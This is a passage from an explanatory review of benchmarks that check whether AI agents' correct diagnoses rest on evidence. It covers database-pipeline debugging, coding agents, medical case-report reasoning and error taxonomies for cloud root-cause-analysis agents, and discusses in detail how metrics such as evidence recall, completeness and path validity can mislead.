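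The unsupported share doesn't clearly rise or fall as models get more accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 13 unsupported correct answers and Gemini 3.5 Flash about four, mostly because GPT-5.6 Sol gave many more correct answers. The differences between models are also uncertain. Grok 4.5's 23% is only nine answers out of 39. When the researchers allowed for variation between environments, the 95% interval for every model extended down to zero.

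Agents also rarely used some kinds of evidence. No model looked at query plans, which show how the database carries out a query, in more than 12% of episodes. In a separate experiment on a warehouse pipeline, GPT-5-mini never opened the incident reports, although they described what users had noticed. With a new prompt that pointed out the reports and included an instruction to trace the problem upstream, GPT-5-mini read them in every run, and its accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.71. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reports from that of the instruction, but either would be an easy improvement to make.

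### Shortcuts from error messages

The 75 unsupported correct answers all came from the 602 episodes with an explicit error, such as a failed build or test. Agents got 326 of these episodes right, so 23% of their correct answers were unsupported. In the other 294 episodes, the data was wrong but nothing raised an error. Agents got only 105 of these right, all with enough evidence. At the 23% rate, about 24 of the 105 would have been unsupported.

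A likely explanation is that error messages reveal the cause. When someone renames a column, the next program to use it fails with a message naming the column it can't find. An agent can diagnose the problem from that message without opening the table where the rename happened. In an early pilot, GPT-5 named the right cause in every column-rename case, but its average recall was 0.37 and 92% of its runs were unsupported. The dashboard with the stale exchange rates offers no such clue, so an agent has to follow the lineage to find the cause, and in doing so it inspects most of the reference path. Agents probably had a perfect record on silent failures because they had no easier way to find the right answer, so the record doesn't show that they were more careful there.

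This also affects how to read the results for individual fault types. On the frozen board, every model had a grounded accuracy between 8% and 15% on column renames. The paper describes these faults as difficult, but grounded accuracy can also be low because agents find the right cause too easily. The pilot suggests that this explains some of the low scores.

Two experiments tested the explanation more directly. When the researchers withheld the build and test logs but kept the precise symptom in the prompt, GPT-5's accuracy barely changed, from 0.43 to 0.42. When they withheld the logs and also made the symptom vague, GPT-5-mini's unsupported correct answers disappeared, but its accuracy fell from 0.35 to 0.10. This fits a shortcut that starts from the symptom text. However, the second experiment had only 20 runs per condition. GPT-5-mini went from seven correct answers, three of them unsupported,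 to two, both supported. Its supported correct answers therefore also fell, from four to two, and two correct answers are too few to show that the shortcut is gone.

Coding benchmarks seem to have a similar problem. *BenchChecker* (2026) finds that models fix bugs more easily when the bug report hints at the solution or includes a case that triggers the bug. One report recommended raising the same type of error that the official fix raises. Of 25 bugs that models failed to fix, none had an explicit hint in its report.

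An error message is sometimes enough to identify the cause, like the log lines in Cloud-OpsBench, but *DataTrace* gives no credit for the message because it is part of the question. The agent can reasonably blame a table if no other table ever contained the missing column, but if the column passed through four tables before reaching the failed query, the agent still has to find out which one changed.

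A method from *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) could distinguish these situations. Each prompt in that study has two hidden versions that look identical until the model checks a missing value, and the same answer is right in one version and wrong in the other. Models gave 21 unsupported answers, of which 11 were right by accident and 10 were wrong. After a controller requested the missing evidence, all 21 were correct. For column renames, researchers could build pairs of pipelines that give the same error message but have the fault in different tables. An agent that relied on the message alone would fail on at least one pipeline in each pair.

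The overall unsupported rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of cases. About two-thirds of the board's episodes had explicit errors. With the same behaviour on each type of case, a board with explicit errors in a tenth of its episodes would have an unsupported rate of about 3% instead of 17%, and its accuracy would fall to about 38%. Real incidents may be closer to that mix. The researchers collected ten incidents reported by database users, and almost all were silent failures in which a query ran normally but answered the wrong question.

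The lack of decoys also made it easier to guess correctly on the board. The exchange-rate example includes two decoys, a harmless copy of the payments data and a report that wrongly blames the dashboard's query. The benchmark can plant decoys like these, but none of the 896 episodes contained any. With decoys, some of the lucky guesses might have been wrong.

### How much depends on the threshold

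The cutoff of 0.5 is a choice, and the unsupported rate is very sensitive to it. The researchers varied it on a separate pool of 20,026 episodes, which had a higher unsupported rate than the frozen board:

| Recall needed to count as supported | Unsupported share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 31% |
| 0.4 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 79% |

The unsupported rate changes in jumps as the recall cutoff moves, because the paths are short. On a path of three objects, recall can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so any cutoff between 0.34 and 0.66 gives the same result. In the pool, 29% of correct answers had a recall of at least 0.5 but less than 0.6. If the pool's paths had two to seven objects, as in the main set of tasks, the only possible values in that range are 1/2 and 4/7, so many of these agents had probably inspected exactly half of the path. The rule flags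 only a recall below 0.5, so it counts their answers as supported. Requiring more than half could have raised the unsupported rate from 41% to nearly 70%.

The ranking of fault types was much more stable across cutoffs, with an average correlation of 0.84 between rankings. Column renames tended to produce the most unsupported answers whatever the cutoff. The metric is therefore better suited to finding which faults lead agents to take shortcuts than to estimating how many correct diagnoses are lucky. Repeating the sweep on the frozen board would help, and the saved trajectories make this possible without rerunning any model.

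### Short routes and broad searches

Like most of the benchmarks discussed so far, *DataTrace* accepts only one reference path per task. The researchers rebuilt the graphs of all 64 board tasks and listed the shortest routes between the nearest symptom and the cause. Twenty-two tasks had more than one. In seven tasks, at least one shortest route covered less than half of the reference path, so an agent that followed only that route would count as unsupported. Four of these seven had only one shortest route, but their reference paths were longer because they combined the routes from several symptoms. An agent may need only one of those routes to find the cause.

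The seven tasks with several shortest routes make up 11% of the board, but the share of wrongly flagged answers could be higher or lower. With seven models and two attempts each, these tasks account for 98 episodes, so in principle they could explain all 75 unsupported answers. That seems unlikely, because these tasks are mostly missing-value and duplicate-key faults, while the shortcuts in the pilot were mostly column renames. The paper doesn't report which tasks the 75 answers came from, and a count by task would settle the matter.

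An agent can also avoid the flag by opening everything. In the exchange-rate table, the agent that inspected twenty objects has perfect recall, so it avoids the flag despite a precision of 0.15. Evidence F1 penalises opening everything, but it also penalises useful checks. If the agent that inspected the full path had also opened both decoys to rule them out, its diagnosis would be better supported, but its precision would fall from 0.75 to 0.50 and its F1 from 0.86 to 0.67.

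Cost may be a better sign of indiscriminate searching than precision. In a pilot with GPT-5 models, the researchers compared three sets of tools. Agents with database tools but no lineage tool had the highest recall, 0.83, at about 3.5 times the cost of agents with tools designed for coding, whose recall was 0.70. According to the paper's text, the agents without lineage also had the worst precision, but in its table their precision is 0.47 and the coding-style agents' is 0.43. Low precision therefore didn't mark the agents that searched most broadly.

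Even with an ideal reference path, recall would still measure what an agent inspected, not what its answer depended on. The researchers began to test this dependence by hiding evidence during runs. They also used the evidence score to train agents.

### Lucky passes in coding agents

Sahoo and colleagues used AgentLens to identify a different kind of luck in coding agents, the "Lucky Pass," which depends on how methodically the agent worked. The overall rate was 10.7%, but it ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

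Of the 122 lucky passes, 42 reached a working fix through repeated trial and error, and 41 made a partial fix that the tests failed to catch. Another 19 made a quick edit and never tested it, 17 of them by Claude Opus 4.6. These quick edits are the closest match to *DataTrace*'s unsupported answers, since the agent stopped before checking. By contrast, an agent that searches a pipeline by trial and error until it finds the fault would have high evidence recall, and *DataTrace* would count its answer as supported. In one of the longest lucky passes, GPT-4.1 made a one-line fix, saw the tests pass and then spent 57 more steps rereading the code, which could not have lowered its evidence recall.

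The 10.7% is therefore not comparable with *DataTrace*'s 17%, and it depends on an equally debatable cutoff. Sahoo and colleagues call a success lucky if it scores below 47 out of 100. They chose 47 for one version of their score because it best separated successes from failures in a pilot, but then applied it to another version that adds ten points for success. They also acknowledge that 15 of the 122 runs took a valid approach that their reference lacked. Excluding those runs lowers the rate to 9.4%.

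## Medical diagnosis: comparison with clinicians' written reasoning

Most of the benchmarks described so far rely on deliberately breaking a system. Researchers can't deliberately make patients ill, so medical benchmarks usually take the diagnosis and the reasoning from case reports, which are journal articles in which doctors describe one patient, often an unusual one, and explain how they reached the diagnosis. The reference chain is then a list of statements extracted from the doctors' prose, and the process metric measures how much of that list appears in the model's written reasoning.

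### From a case report to a list of reasons

For *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) started with 98,994 case reports from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers. They kept the 28,313 that mention "differential", as in differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. OpenAI's o4-mini then split each report into the information the doctors had before they formed a theory, a numbered list of reasons, and the final diagnosis. The list had to cover every alternative diagnosis in the article, with a quotation showing why it became more or less likely. After further filtering by language models, 14,489 cases remained, 897 of them for testing.

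One patient developed psychosis after a liver transplant for Wilson disease, a genetic disorder in which copper builds up in the body. The diagnosis was schizophrenia. The reference gives three reasons, each ruling out another cause: tests showed no copper build-up, the level of an anti-rejection drug hadn't risen before the psychosis began, and the doctors found no drug use or other illness that would explain it. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, ruled out copper build-up but not the other two causes, and answered "post-liver-transplant psychosis".

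To score a model, o4-mini checks the model's reasoning for a statement equivalent to each reference reason. Reasoning recall is the share of reference reasons with a match, averaged over all cases. Llama's recall on the transplant case was 1/3.

Four physicians reviewed 100 extracted cases and judged the reasoning faithful to the report and clinically relevant in 93%. In a separate check of the matching, one physician agreed with 84 of 89 decisions. Those decisions covered 89 reasons from 33 cases, an average of fewer than three per case, so a model's recall on a typical case can take only a few values.

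| Model | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in ten | Reasoning recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 47.0% | 64.5% | not available |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.0% | 48.0% | 64.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 27.2% | 39.8% | 59.0% |
| MedReason-8B | 24.8% | 38.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1% | 33.2% | 45.1% |

OpenAI's o3, the most accurate model, has no recall score because OpenAI doesn't release its full reasoning. Among the other models, recall and accuracy have a correlation of 0.71. But Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning from a correct attempt whenever a model had one, so more of the reasoning scored for accurate models came from correct attempts. This could produce some of the correlation.

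Training on the extracted reasons improved both measures. Llama's ten-attempt accuracy rose from 33.2% to 47.9%, while its recall rose only from 45.1% to 48.5%. The paper's abstract gives average relative gains of 29% for accuracy and 41% for recall across three models, but its results table implies that the larger gain was in accuracy.

### Efficiency, factuality and completeness

*Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also scores statements that the case report doesn't contain. Its benchmark, MedR-Bench, has 1,453 cases, 957 on diagnosis and the rest on treatment. GPT-4o summarised the reference reasoning from each report's discussion section.

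GPT-4o also does the scoring. It labels each step of a model's reasoning as a citation of the case, a repetition, a redundancy or actual reasoning, and only the last kind counts as effective. For each effective step, it searches the web, summarises the top three pages and decides whether the step agrees with them. Finally, it splits the reference into steps and looks for each one in the model's reasoning. The three metrics are:

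Efficiency = effective steps ÷ all the model's steps

Factuality = factually correct effective steps ÷ effective steps

Completeness = reference steps found ÷ all reference steps

Completeness is another name for reasoning recall. Four evaluators checked 100 samples of each type of judgement by GPT-4o and found that 98% were correct for effectiveness, 99% for factuality and 90% for completeness. The paper doesn't describe the evaluators as physicians.

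When the models received all the test results, they scored as follows:

| Model | Diagnostic accuracy | Efficiency | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8% | 97.2% | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 86.8% | 95.9% | 98.2% | 83.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 85.1% | 71.2% | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Baichuan-M1 | 84.4% | 92.8% | 96.8% | 75.1% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 83.9% | 94.3% | 94.9% | 75.4% |

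These models are nearly two years old, so their scores are more useful for comparing the metrics than for judging current systems. QwQ has the worst efficiency and factuality but the second-best completeness, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to its verbosity.

Completeness also depends on the evidence available to the model. In another setting, DeepSeek-R1 had one chance to request tests and requested only 43.6% of those the doctors had run. Its accuracy fell to 71.8% and its completeness to 54.9%. A model can't cite a scan it never requested, so some gaps in its reasoning come from missing evidence.

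### Three of five reasons, and four more

Suppose a woman becomes breathless after an operation, and her doctors diagnose a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They give five reasons in their report. Surgery raises the risk of clots, one calf is swollen, a clear chest X-ray makes pneumonia less likely, normal heart tests make a heart attack less likely, and a scan shows the clot.

A model's answer includes the surgery, the calf and the scan. It also includes the points that her fast pulse and low oxygen both fit a clot, that the lack of wheezing counts against asthma, and that her normal blood pressure makes the most dangerous kind of clot less likely. The answer's recall is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 and its precision is 3 ÷ 7 = 0.43. The table compares it with three other answers, assuming that every statement is effective and all the reference reasons are true.

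| What the model wrote | Recall | Precision | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three matching reasons only | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same three, plus four true ones | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| The same three, plus four false ones | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| All five, plus fifteen others, five of them false | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The last answer ranks first on recall because extra statements can raise recall but never lower it. Precision wrongly gives the four true additions the same score as the four false ones. The woman's doctors could have mentioned her pulse but didn't. Wu and colleagues leave precision out because a case report may not list every valid reason.

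Longer reasoning does seem to score higher in practice. In *MedCaseReasoning*, the correlation between the length of a model's reasoning and its recall was 0.79, though the p-value implies that this rests on only eight models. MedR-Bench has a more direct comparison, because DeepSeek-R1 produces two texts for each case: its thinking, and a step-by-step summary in its answer. On the same cases, completeness was 90.8% for the thinking and 78.3% for the summary, a larger gap than the one between the best and worst models in the table above. Some of this difference may reflect more careful diagnosis rather than padding. Comparing models at a fixed number of statements would help separate the two explanations.

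Factuality is the best of these measures for judging additions, but as Qiu and colleagues describe it, the scorer compares each step with web pages, not with the patient's record. If the model wrote that a raised D-dimer (a blood marker of clotting) supports the diagnosis, the scorer would find support for the medical claim online even if nobody had measured the woman's D-dimer. A scorer needs to check both the medical claim and the finding it relies on.

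A newer benchmark, *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (Yang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), again uses a measure close to precision. It tests 15 models on 1,089 case reports with images, releasing the information over several rounds. It splits the model's reasoning and the reference into small facts and defines hallucination as the share of the model's facts that the reference doesn't support. By that definition, the woman's pulse and oxygen level would count as hallucinations.

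The scores suggest that the judge didn't apply the definition literally. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination score of 0.085 and a fact density (the share of its facts that were valid) of 0.412, so about half of its facts were neither valid nor hallucinated. These facts may have been true but irrelevant, a category the definitions don't include.

In the same study, GPT-5 had the best fact recall, 0.599, and gave a completely correct diagnosis in 33.9% of cases. Among models with lower recall, recall predicted diagnostic accuracy poorly. Qwen3-VL-32B, a model with downloadable weights, nearly matched Gemini 3 Pro on recall (0.524 against 0.527) but scored only 0.718 out of 2 for its diagnoses, against Gemini's 1.038. In one case of tick-borne encephalitis, a model recognised the fever, the abnormal brain scan and the relevant antibodies but diagnosed a different inflammation of the brain.

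### Causes and arguments

The lists of reasons in these benchmarks, including the one from the breathless woman's doctors, are evidential arguments, in which a finding makes a diagnosis more or less likely. They are not causal chains like database → inventory → checkout → frontend. The causal chain in her case would be something like clot → blocked blood flow in the lungs → low oxygen → breathlessness.

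Sometimes the argument follows the causal chain in reverse. The clot lowers the oxygen, so low oxygen suggests a clot. The clear X-ray isn't part of the chain, because the clot didn't cause it, but it is evidence against pneumonia, which would probably have made the X-ray look different. Most reasons for rejecting rival diagnoses are of this kind, as are all three reference reasons in the schizophrenia case.

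A correct causal chain can also be poor evidence. A model could correctly explain how a clot causes breathlessness without giving any reason to think this woman has one, because the explanation is the same for every patient with a clot. The argument for a diagnosis is more useful than the causal chain to someone deciding whether to believe it. In software, a reference chain from fault injection shows how the failure spread, while the evidence requirements in Cloud-OpsBench are closer to a doctor's argument.

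*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) represents such arguments as graphs. A language model produced the graphs from 750 diagnoses written by five models. Some edges show that a finding supports a diagnosis, counts against it or distinguishes it from another. Others show where a model revised an earlier conclusion, but no edge represents causation. Patel, a physician, checked 30 of the graphs and found 98.4% of their 1,783 edges correct.

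The study has no reference graph, so it compares the models' graphs with one another. The average similarity between two models' graphs was 0.488 when both diagnosed a case correctly and 0.484 when both were wrong. Patel concludes that accuracy and graph structure measure different things. Another possible explanation is that the similarity score barely reflects medical content. In comparisons between different cases, about 89% of the score came from the general form of the graphs and only about 0.3% from shared findings and diagnoses. Edge F1 against a physician's graph of the same case would better test whether a model's argument was right.

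### What a case report leaves out

Doctors write a case report after they know the diagnosis. They may have ordered a test on a hunch, pursued the wrong disease for a week or asked a colleague who recognised the disease at once. A journal article has limited space for any of this, and its readers mainly want to know what distinguishes the disease from similar ones. The published reasoning can therefore be accurate and still differ from how the doctors reached the diagnosis.

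Case reports rarely explain why the doctors chose particular tests, so Qiu and colleagues had almost nothing to compare the models' reasoning with and couldn't calculate completeness for that part of their benchmark.

The reference list can also include reasons based on findings that the model was never shown. In the full example that Wu and colleagues print, the diagnosis is sebaceous carcinoma, a rare cancer, in a woman's breast. The reference reasons concern how the tumour cells look under a microscope and how they react to a stain. The model's version of the case mentions neither feature and ends before surgery, with a biopsy that showed a different kind of cancer. The model could state these facts from general knowledge, but it couldn't have observed them in this patient. One of the automatic filters was supposed to reject reasons that rely on withheld findings, but this case passed.

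The order of events is even less reliable. *DiagTrace* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the final diagnosis and scores which evidence it requests to reconstruct the case, and in what order. The paper acknowledges that its reference follows the order of the source article, not an established clinical timeline. Two annotators also checked two cases in full and found discrepancies with the article's order in both. Of the four models, Kimi K2.5 covered the most categories of evidence but scored lowest for order, which could mean that it worked unsystematically or only that it didn't follow the article.

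To test how much evidence a model could collect without thinking about the patient, that study also ran a fixed checklist that made the same requests in each of 16 cases. GPT-4.1 mini recovered only about 2 percentage points more of the recorded evidence than the checklist did, while Kimi K2.5 recovered about 21 points more. A benchmark that reports evidence recall should include a baseline like this.

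Case reports leave out the hunches and wrong turns behind a diagnosis. This matters less than it first appears for scoring written reasoning, because a doctor reviewing a model's diagnosis needs only a sound argument. The larger problem is treating one published argument as the only sound one. Wu and colleagues describe recall as agreement with how clinicians tend to reason, not with a single gold standard.

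### Reasoning written for the benchmark

Another option is to have physicians write the reference reasoning without hindsight. *ASCENT* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits 1,238 questions from US medical licensing exams into stages, such as the patient's history, the physical examination and the laboratory results. Each stage after the first complaint has a list of suspected conditions and a rationale based only on what is known so far. The scorer uses F1 to compare the model's suspected conditions with the reference list at each stage. A model that suspects the right disease before the evidence supports it can therefore lose points.

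This fixes the problem of order but introduces others. The cases come from exam questions, which are tidier than real clinical cases. The references also aren't purely human, since DeepSeek-R1 drafted 558 of the 1,238 cases and the reviewers left 57.1% of those drafts unchanged. DeepSeek-R1 is also one of the models tested, so its score may benefit from references that resemble its own reasoning. At each stage, the model being tested is given the reference's earlier conclusions, so the main score doesn't measure how its own early mistakes would affect later stages.

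Experts can also grade the reasoning directly, so a valid argument gets credit even if no reference contains it. In *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, four kidney specialists scored nine steps of each model's reasoning from 0 to 2 without knowing which model had written it. They graded only nine cases, far too few to compare models on different diseases. Still, expert grades for a set that size could show how often automatic matching marks down a valid argument.

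## Reading agents' transcripts for reasoning errors

Most of the metrics so far compare an agent's work with a reference, such as a causal chain, a list of evidence or a doctor's argument. Another approach is to read the agent's transcript (its trajectory, including the written reasoning) and look for mistakes, such as invented evidence or a cause that comes after its effect. A reader can spot many of these mistakes without knowing the correct chain. Three studies from 2026 did this using incidents from OpenRCA, which has no reference chains.

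The largest study is by Riddell and colleagues at the University of Waterloo. It has 48,000 runs but only 300 faults, because the researchers repeated each fault with 16 combinations of model and workflow and with several versions of the input. Of the faults, 152 come from a dataset called GAIA and 148 from OpenRCA's online market. Some of the GAIA faults are time-shifted copies of others, which the researchers added because certain fault types were rare.

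Programs first turned the raw telemetry into a list of alerts, so these agents didn't have to search it themselves. The agents used a few simple tools to explore a map of the system, which shows which services call each other and which machines they run on. This setup keeps weak coding skills from looking like weak reasoning. The researchers compared six open models in three workflows: ReAct, Plan-and-Execute, and a single reply with all the alerts and the whole map in the prompt. Each run had to end with three ranked hypotheses.

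### A path on the map

The researchers had no reference chains, so they couldn't check whether a stated path was correct. Instead, they measured path validity, which requires only that every step follows a link on the map. In the web shop, the path database → payments → checkout → frontend would be valid if payments reads from the database, even if the fault travelled only through inventory. A path that starts at a healthy service can also be valid.

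A valid path is also easy to get, because one of the tools lists every path between two components. An agent could pick a component at random, look up its paths to an alert and copy one. The path would be valid whenever the map connected the component to the alert, but the agent's full diagnosis (the component and the fault type) would be right about 2% of the time on GAIA.

The table shows results for the top-ranked hypothesis on GAIA.

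| Model | Workflow | Path validity | Full diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | Plan-and-Execute | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3 | ReAct | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 | Single reply | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Single reply | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 3 4B | Single reply | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 3 4B | ReAct | 0.01 | 0.27 |

At least 49% of Llama 3.3's top hypotheses with Plan-and-Execute had a valid path but a wrong diagnosis. Nearly all of Qwen 3 4B's correct diagnoses with ReAct had an invalid path. The mismatch was more extreme on the market data, where Llama 3.3 with ReAct had a path validity of 0.54 but got the full diagnosis right only 0.3% of the time, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing.

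Qwen 3 4B scored badly on path validity with ReAct because it used the map tools in only 23.4% of runs and had to guess the links in the rest. When it had the map in its prompt, its path validity rose to 0.13 but its accuracy stayed at 0.27, so knowing the map better evidently didn't help it name the fault.

An invalid path isn't always wrong either. The map records calls between services, but not between their running copies. If a fault spreads from a copy of one service to a copy of another, the agent's path therefore has to go up to the first service, across to the second and down to its copy. An agent that links the two copies directly fails the check, even if the request records contain exactly that call. The instructions for labelling errors say not to penalise this shortcut, which the researchers considered harmless.

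This might help explain why, surprisingly, path validity rose by as much as 0.28 when the researchers withheld alerts from the request records. They think these alerts distracted the models from other relationships, such as which machine a service runs on. But agents may also have been failing the check because they copied direct links from the records.

The direction of the links could matter too. The map has separate links for each direction of hosting ("hosts" and "hosted-on"), but the paper describes only one kind of link for calls. If that link runs only from caller to callee, the correct chain in the web shop would fail and the reversed chain would pass, unless the map's data-flow links cover the other direction.

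Path validity is therefore best used to catch invented links. It is weak evidence of whether an agent understood an incident, and a benchmark that gave credit for it would mostly reward agents for looking up paths.

### Two lists of errors

To classify errors, Riddell and colleagues began by reading 30 outputs and naming the mistakes they found. Over seven more rounds, a person and a language model each labelled 20 new outputs, and the researchers revised the definitions after each round. The last round needed only minor changes. The final list has 16 types:

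- Eight concern a single hypothesis: inventing evidence, misreading a measurement, blaming the component that reported a symptom, putting a cause after its effect, claiming an unsupported causal link, blaming one running copy without evidence that singles it out, selecting evidence arbitrarily, and relying on evidence that is too weak.
- Four concern the whole transcript: failing to update a belief, treating an imagined tool result as real, speculating at length, and repeating work without making progress.
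- Four can occur anywhere: anchoring on one hypothesis, logical fallacies, self-contradiction, and arithmetic mistakes.

The list comes from 170 outputs, so it may lack rare errors. An error that occurs in 1% of transcripts has an 18% chance of not appearing in a sample that size.

OpenAI's GPT-5 then labelled 3,073 transcripts, about 100 for each combination of dataset, model and workflow. The average transcript had about five of the 16 error types. The most common errors were in individual hypotheses, which often rested on weak or invented evidence.

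In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) drew up a different list. They ran OpenRCA's own agent on all 335 incidents with five models, for a total of 1,675 runs. In this agent, a controller decides what to investigate and an executor writes and runs the code. Claude Opus 4.5 first described the failures without preset categories. The researchers merged its descriptions into 12 types of "pitfall", and Claude then reviewed the runs again, answering a yes-or-no question for each type, such as whether the agent had skipped a relevant component. The researchers say they verified the classifications, but don't report how often they disagreed with Claude.

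| Pitfall | Overall | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting what the data means | 71.2% | 66.9–79.5% |
| Skipping relevant measurements or components | 63.9% | 53.7–73.5% |
| Mistaking a symptom for the cause | 39.9% | 34.2–45.4% |
| Writing code that fails | 27.2% | 1.8–65.5% |
| Using only one kind of telemetry | 26.9% | 12.2–39.3% |
| Analysing the wrong time window | 23.3% | 14.0–33.9% |
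| Not checking a finding against another source | 18.6% | 11.9–35.4% |
| Code that doesn't match the controller's instruction | 18.8% of steps | 0.5–25.5% |
| Repeating a failed approach | 8.3% of steps | 0–17.6% |
| Controller misunderstanding the executor's result | 3.4% of steps | 0–6.4% |
| Running out of steps | 4.1% | 0–10.4% |
| Running out of memory | 2 of 41 bank incidents | not given |

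It is unclear what total the three percentages for steps are based on. The paper's table gives the sample as 1,675 runs, but it lists 405 mismatches as 18.8%, which implies a total of about 2,150. That total is also far below the roughly 18,600 steps in all the runs. It would fit the number of steps from 41 bank incidents, the number of incidents the researchers used in a later experiment, so these rates may describe only a small part of the data.

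Every model often misinterpreted data and skipped relevant measurements or components. Kim and colleagues attribute both errors to the agent framework, because it was the same for all the models. But the incidents, the telemetry and the labelling model were also the same. With hundreds of measurements available, almost any investigation skips something that a reader could call relevant. Running the same models in a second framework would better test whether the framework is the cause.

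The five models include Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the most accurate model whose transcripts GPT-5 labeled was Qwen 3 32B, from 2025. Current models are much stronger, so the lists of errors will probably stay useful longer than the figures for how often each error occurred.

### What thirty transcripts can support

To check GPT-5's labels, two of the Waterloo researchers independently reviewed 30 of the transcripts it had labelled. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, which is very high, and mention a 95% confidence interval without giving its bounds. It is unclear whether the kappa measures agreement between the two researchers or between them and GPT-5. If it measures agreement between the researchers, it doesn't directly test GPT-5's labels.

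At best, the figure shows that people who helped write the definitions can apply them consistently to typical transcripts. With only 30 transcripts, it can't establish that the labels are reliable for each type of error. If one reviewer finds an error in three transcripts and the other finds it in only two of those three, that single disagreement lowers the kappa for that error from 1 to 0.78. An error that occurs in 2% of transcripts probably wouldn't appear in the sample.

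The sample of 30 transcripts also cannot validate comparisons between models, because it averages less than one transcript for each of the 32 combinations of dataset, model and workflow. If GPT-5 labelled long, rambling transcripts more harshly than short ones, the sample would be too small to reveal it.

The labelling instructions create two other problems. When GPT-5 finds invented evidence in a hypothesis, it stops checking that hypothesis for the other seven errors of this kind, so those errors are undercounted. The instructions also say to use the correct diagnosis only as context, which implies that GPT-5 could see it. A labeller who knows that an agent blamed the wrong service is probably more likely to call the agent's choice of evidence arbitrary. Hiding the correct diagnosis from the labeller would avoid this.

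### Errors that accompany wrong answers

Riddell and colleagues also measured how each error relates to accuracy:

Risk difference = share correct when the error is present − share correct when it is absent

Four errors had the clearest negative association with correct answers: anchoring, stalled progress, arbitrary evidence selection and failure to update a belief. The paper gives only thresholds for these errors. For each, the risk difference was below −0.15, and a correct answer was at least 45% less likely when the error was present. For example, accuracy of 35% without the error and 19% with it would meet both thresholds.

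Two errors, blaming the component that reported the symptom and relying on weak evidence, seemed to accompany correct answers. This pattern is an artefact of pooling the three hypotheses in each run. A run counted as correct if any of its hypotheses was correct, and as containing an error if any of them contained that error.

Suppose an agent in the web shop correctly blames the database, with good evidence. It must also give two more hypotheses, so it adds a network fault at the frontend because the errors appeared there. GPT-5 flags the frontend hypothesis for both reasoning errors, and the run is recorded as a correct diagnosis with faulty reasoning. The researchers noticed that models often added extra hypotheses in this way. Comparing each hypothesis only with its own reasoning errors would remove the artefact.

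Pooling probably exaggerates the harm from anchoring too. An agent that proposes three faults in the same component has one chance to name the right component, while an agent that proposes faults in three different components has three chances. The anchored agent will be wrong more often even if its first choice is just as good.

Differences between datasets can also create an association. Suppose an error has no effect on accuracy, which is 30% on an easy dataset and 3% on a hard one. If the error occurs in 20% of transcripts on the easy dataset and 60% on the hard one, and both have the same number of transcripts, then:

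Accuracy with the error = (0.2 × 30% + 0.6 × 3%) ÷ 0.8 = 10%

Accuracy without it = (0.8 × 30% + 0.4 × 3%) ÷ 1.2 = 21%

The error appears to halve accuracy, but fixing it wouldn't improve accuracy. The accuracies in this example are close to Qwen 3 32B's on GAIA and the market data. Weak models could also make an error look more harmful than it is, since they stall more and diagnose worse. The risk difference as defined doesn't adjust for either.

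The study's own results show that such associations can be misleading. Long speculation was associated with more correct answers under ReAct but far fewer under Plan-and-Execute. Execution errors, such as hitting the step limit, probably explain the difference. If a run breaks down before the agent gives an answer, it counts as wrong however well the agent reasoned. Execution errors occurred in 80.6% of the speculative Plan-and-Execute runs, compared with 0.5% of the speculative ReAct runs.

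Kim and colleagues don't compare correct and incorrect runs, so their frequencies can't establish even an association between pitfalls and incorrect runs. Only about 125 of the 1,675 runs were fully correct, so the 71.2% rate of misinterpreted data is possible whether all of them contained this pitfall or none did.

### Answers that depart from the analysis

An agent's answer can also contradict its own analysis. Lee and colleagues found this in 433 of 640 Qwen3-4B transcripts (68%), eight for each of 80 bank incidents. The 640 include transcripts with correct answers, so the 68% is not a share of failures.

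Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript twice, and a third time if the first two judgements differed. The first two judgements agreed on 88% to 100% of transcripts, depending on the question, with a kappa of 0.68 to 0.83. The model was fairly consistent with itself, but this is weaker evidence than agreement with an independent reader. However, the researchers reviewed all the final judgements.

In one published example, the true cause was a server called IG02. Qwen3-4B noted that the Tomcat servers depended on other servers, and suggested that the problem might have started at the Apache web servers. It then named Tomcat01 as the cause because Tomcat01 had high memory use and repeated log entries about memory. That answer contradicts the model's analysis, but following the analysis would also have led to the wrong answer, a healthy Apache server.

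The model probably often followed its own analysis to a wrong answer. With the same kind of prompt, Qwen3-4B's first answer was right 16% of the time. If that rate applies to the 640 transcripts, about 102 had correct answers. The model followed its own analysis in 207 transcripts, so even if these included all the correct answers, about half of the 207 would still have been wrong.

Changing a diagnosis isn't always an error. An agent might first blame the database, then see that its readings are normal and blame checkout instead. The final answer would contradict the earlier conclusion, but the reasoning would be sound. A contradiction is more worrying when the agent gives no reason for it, or a bad one.

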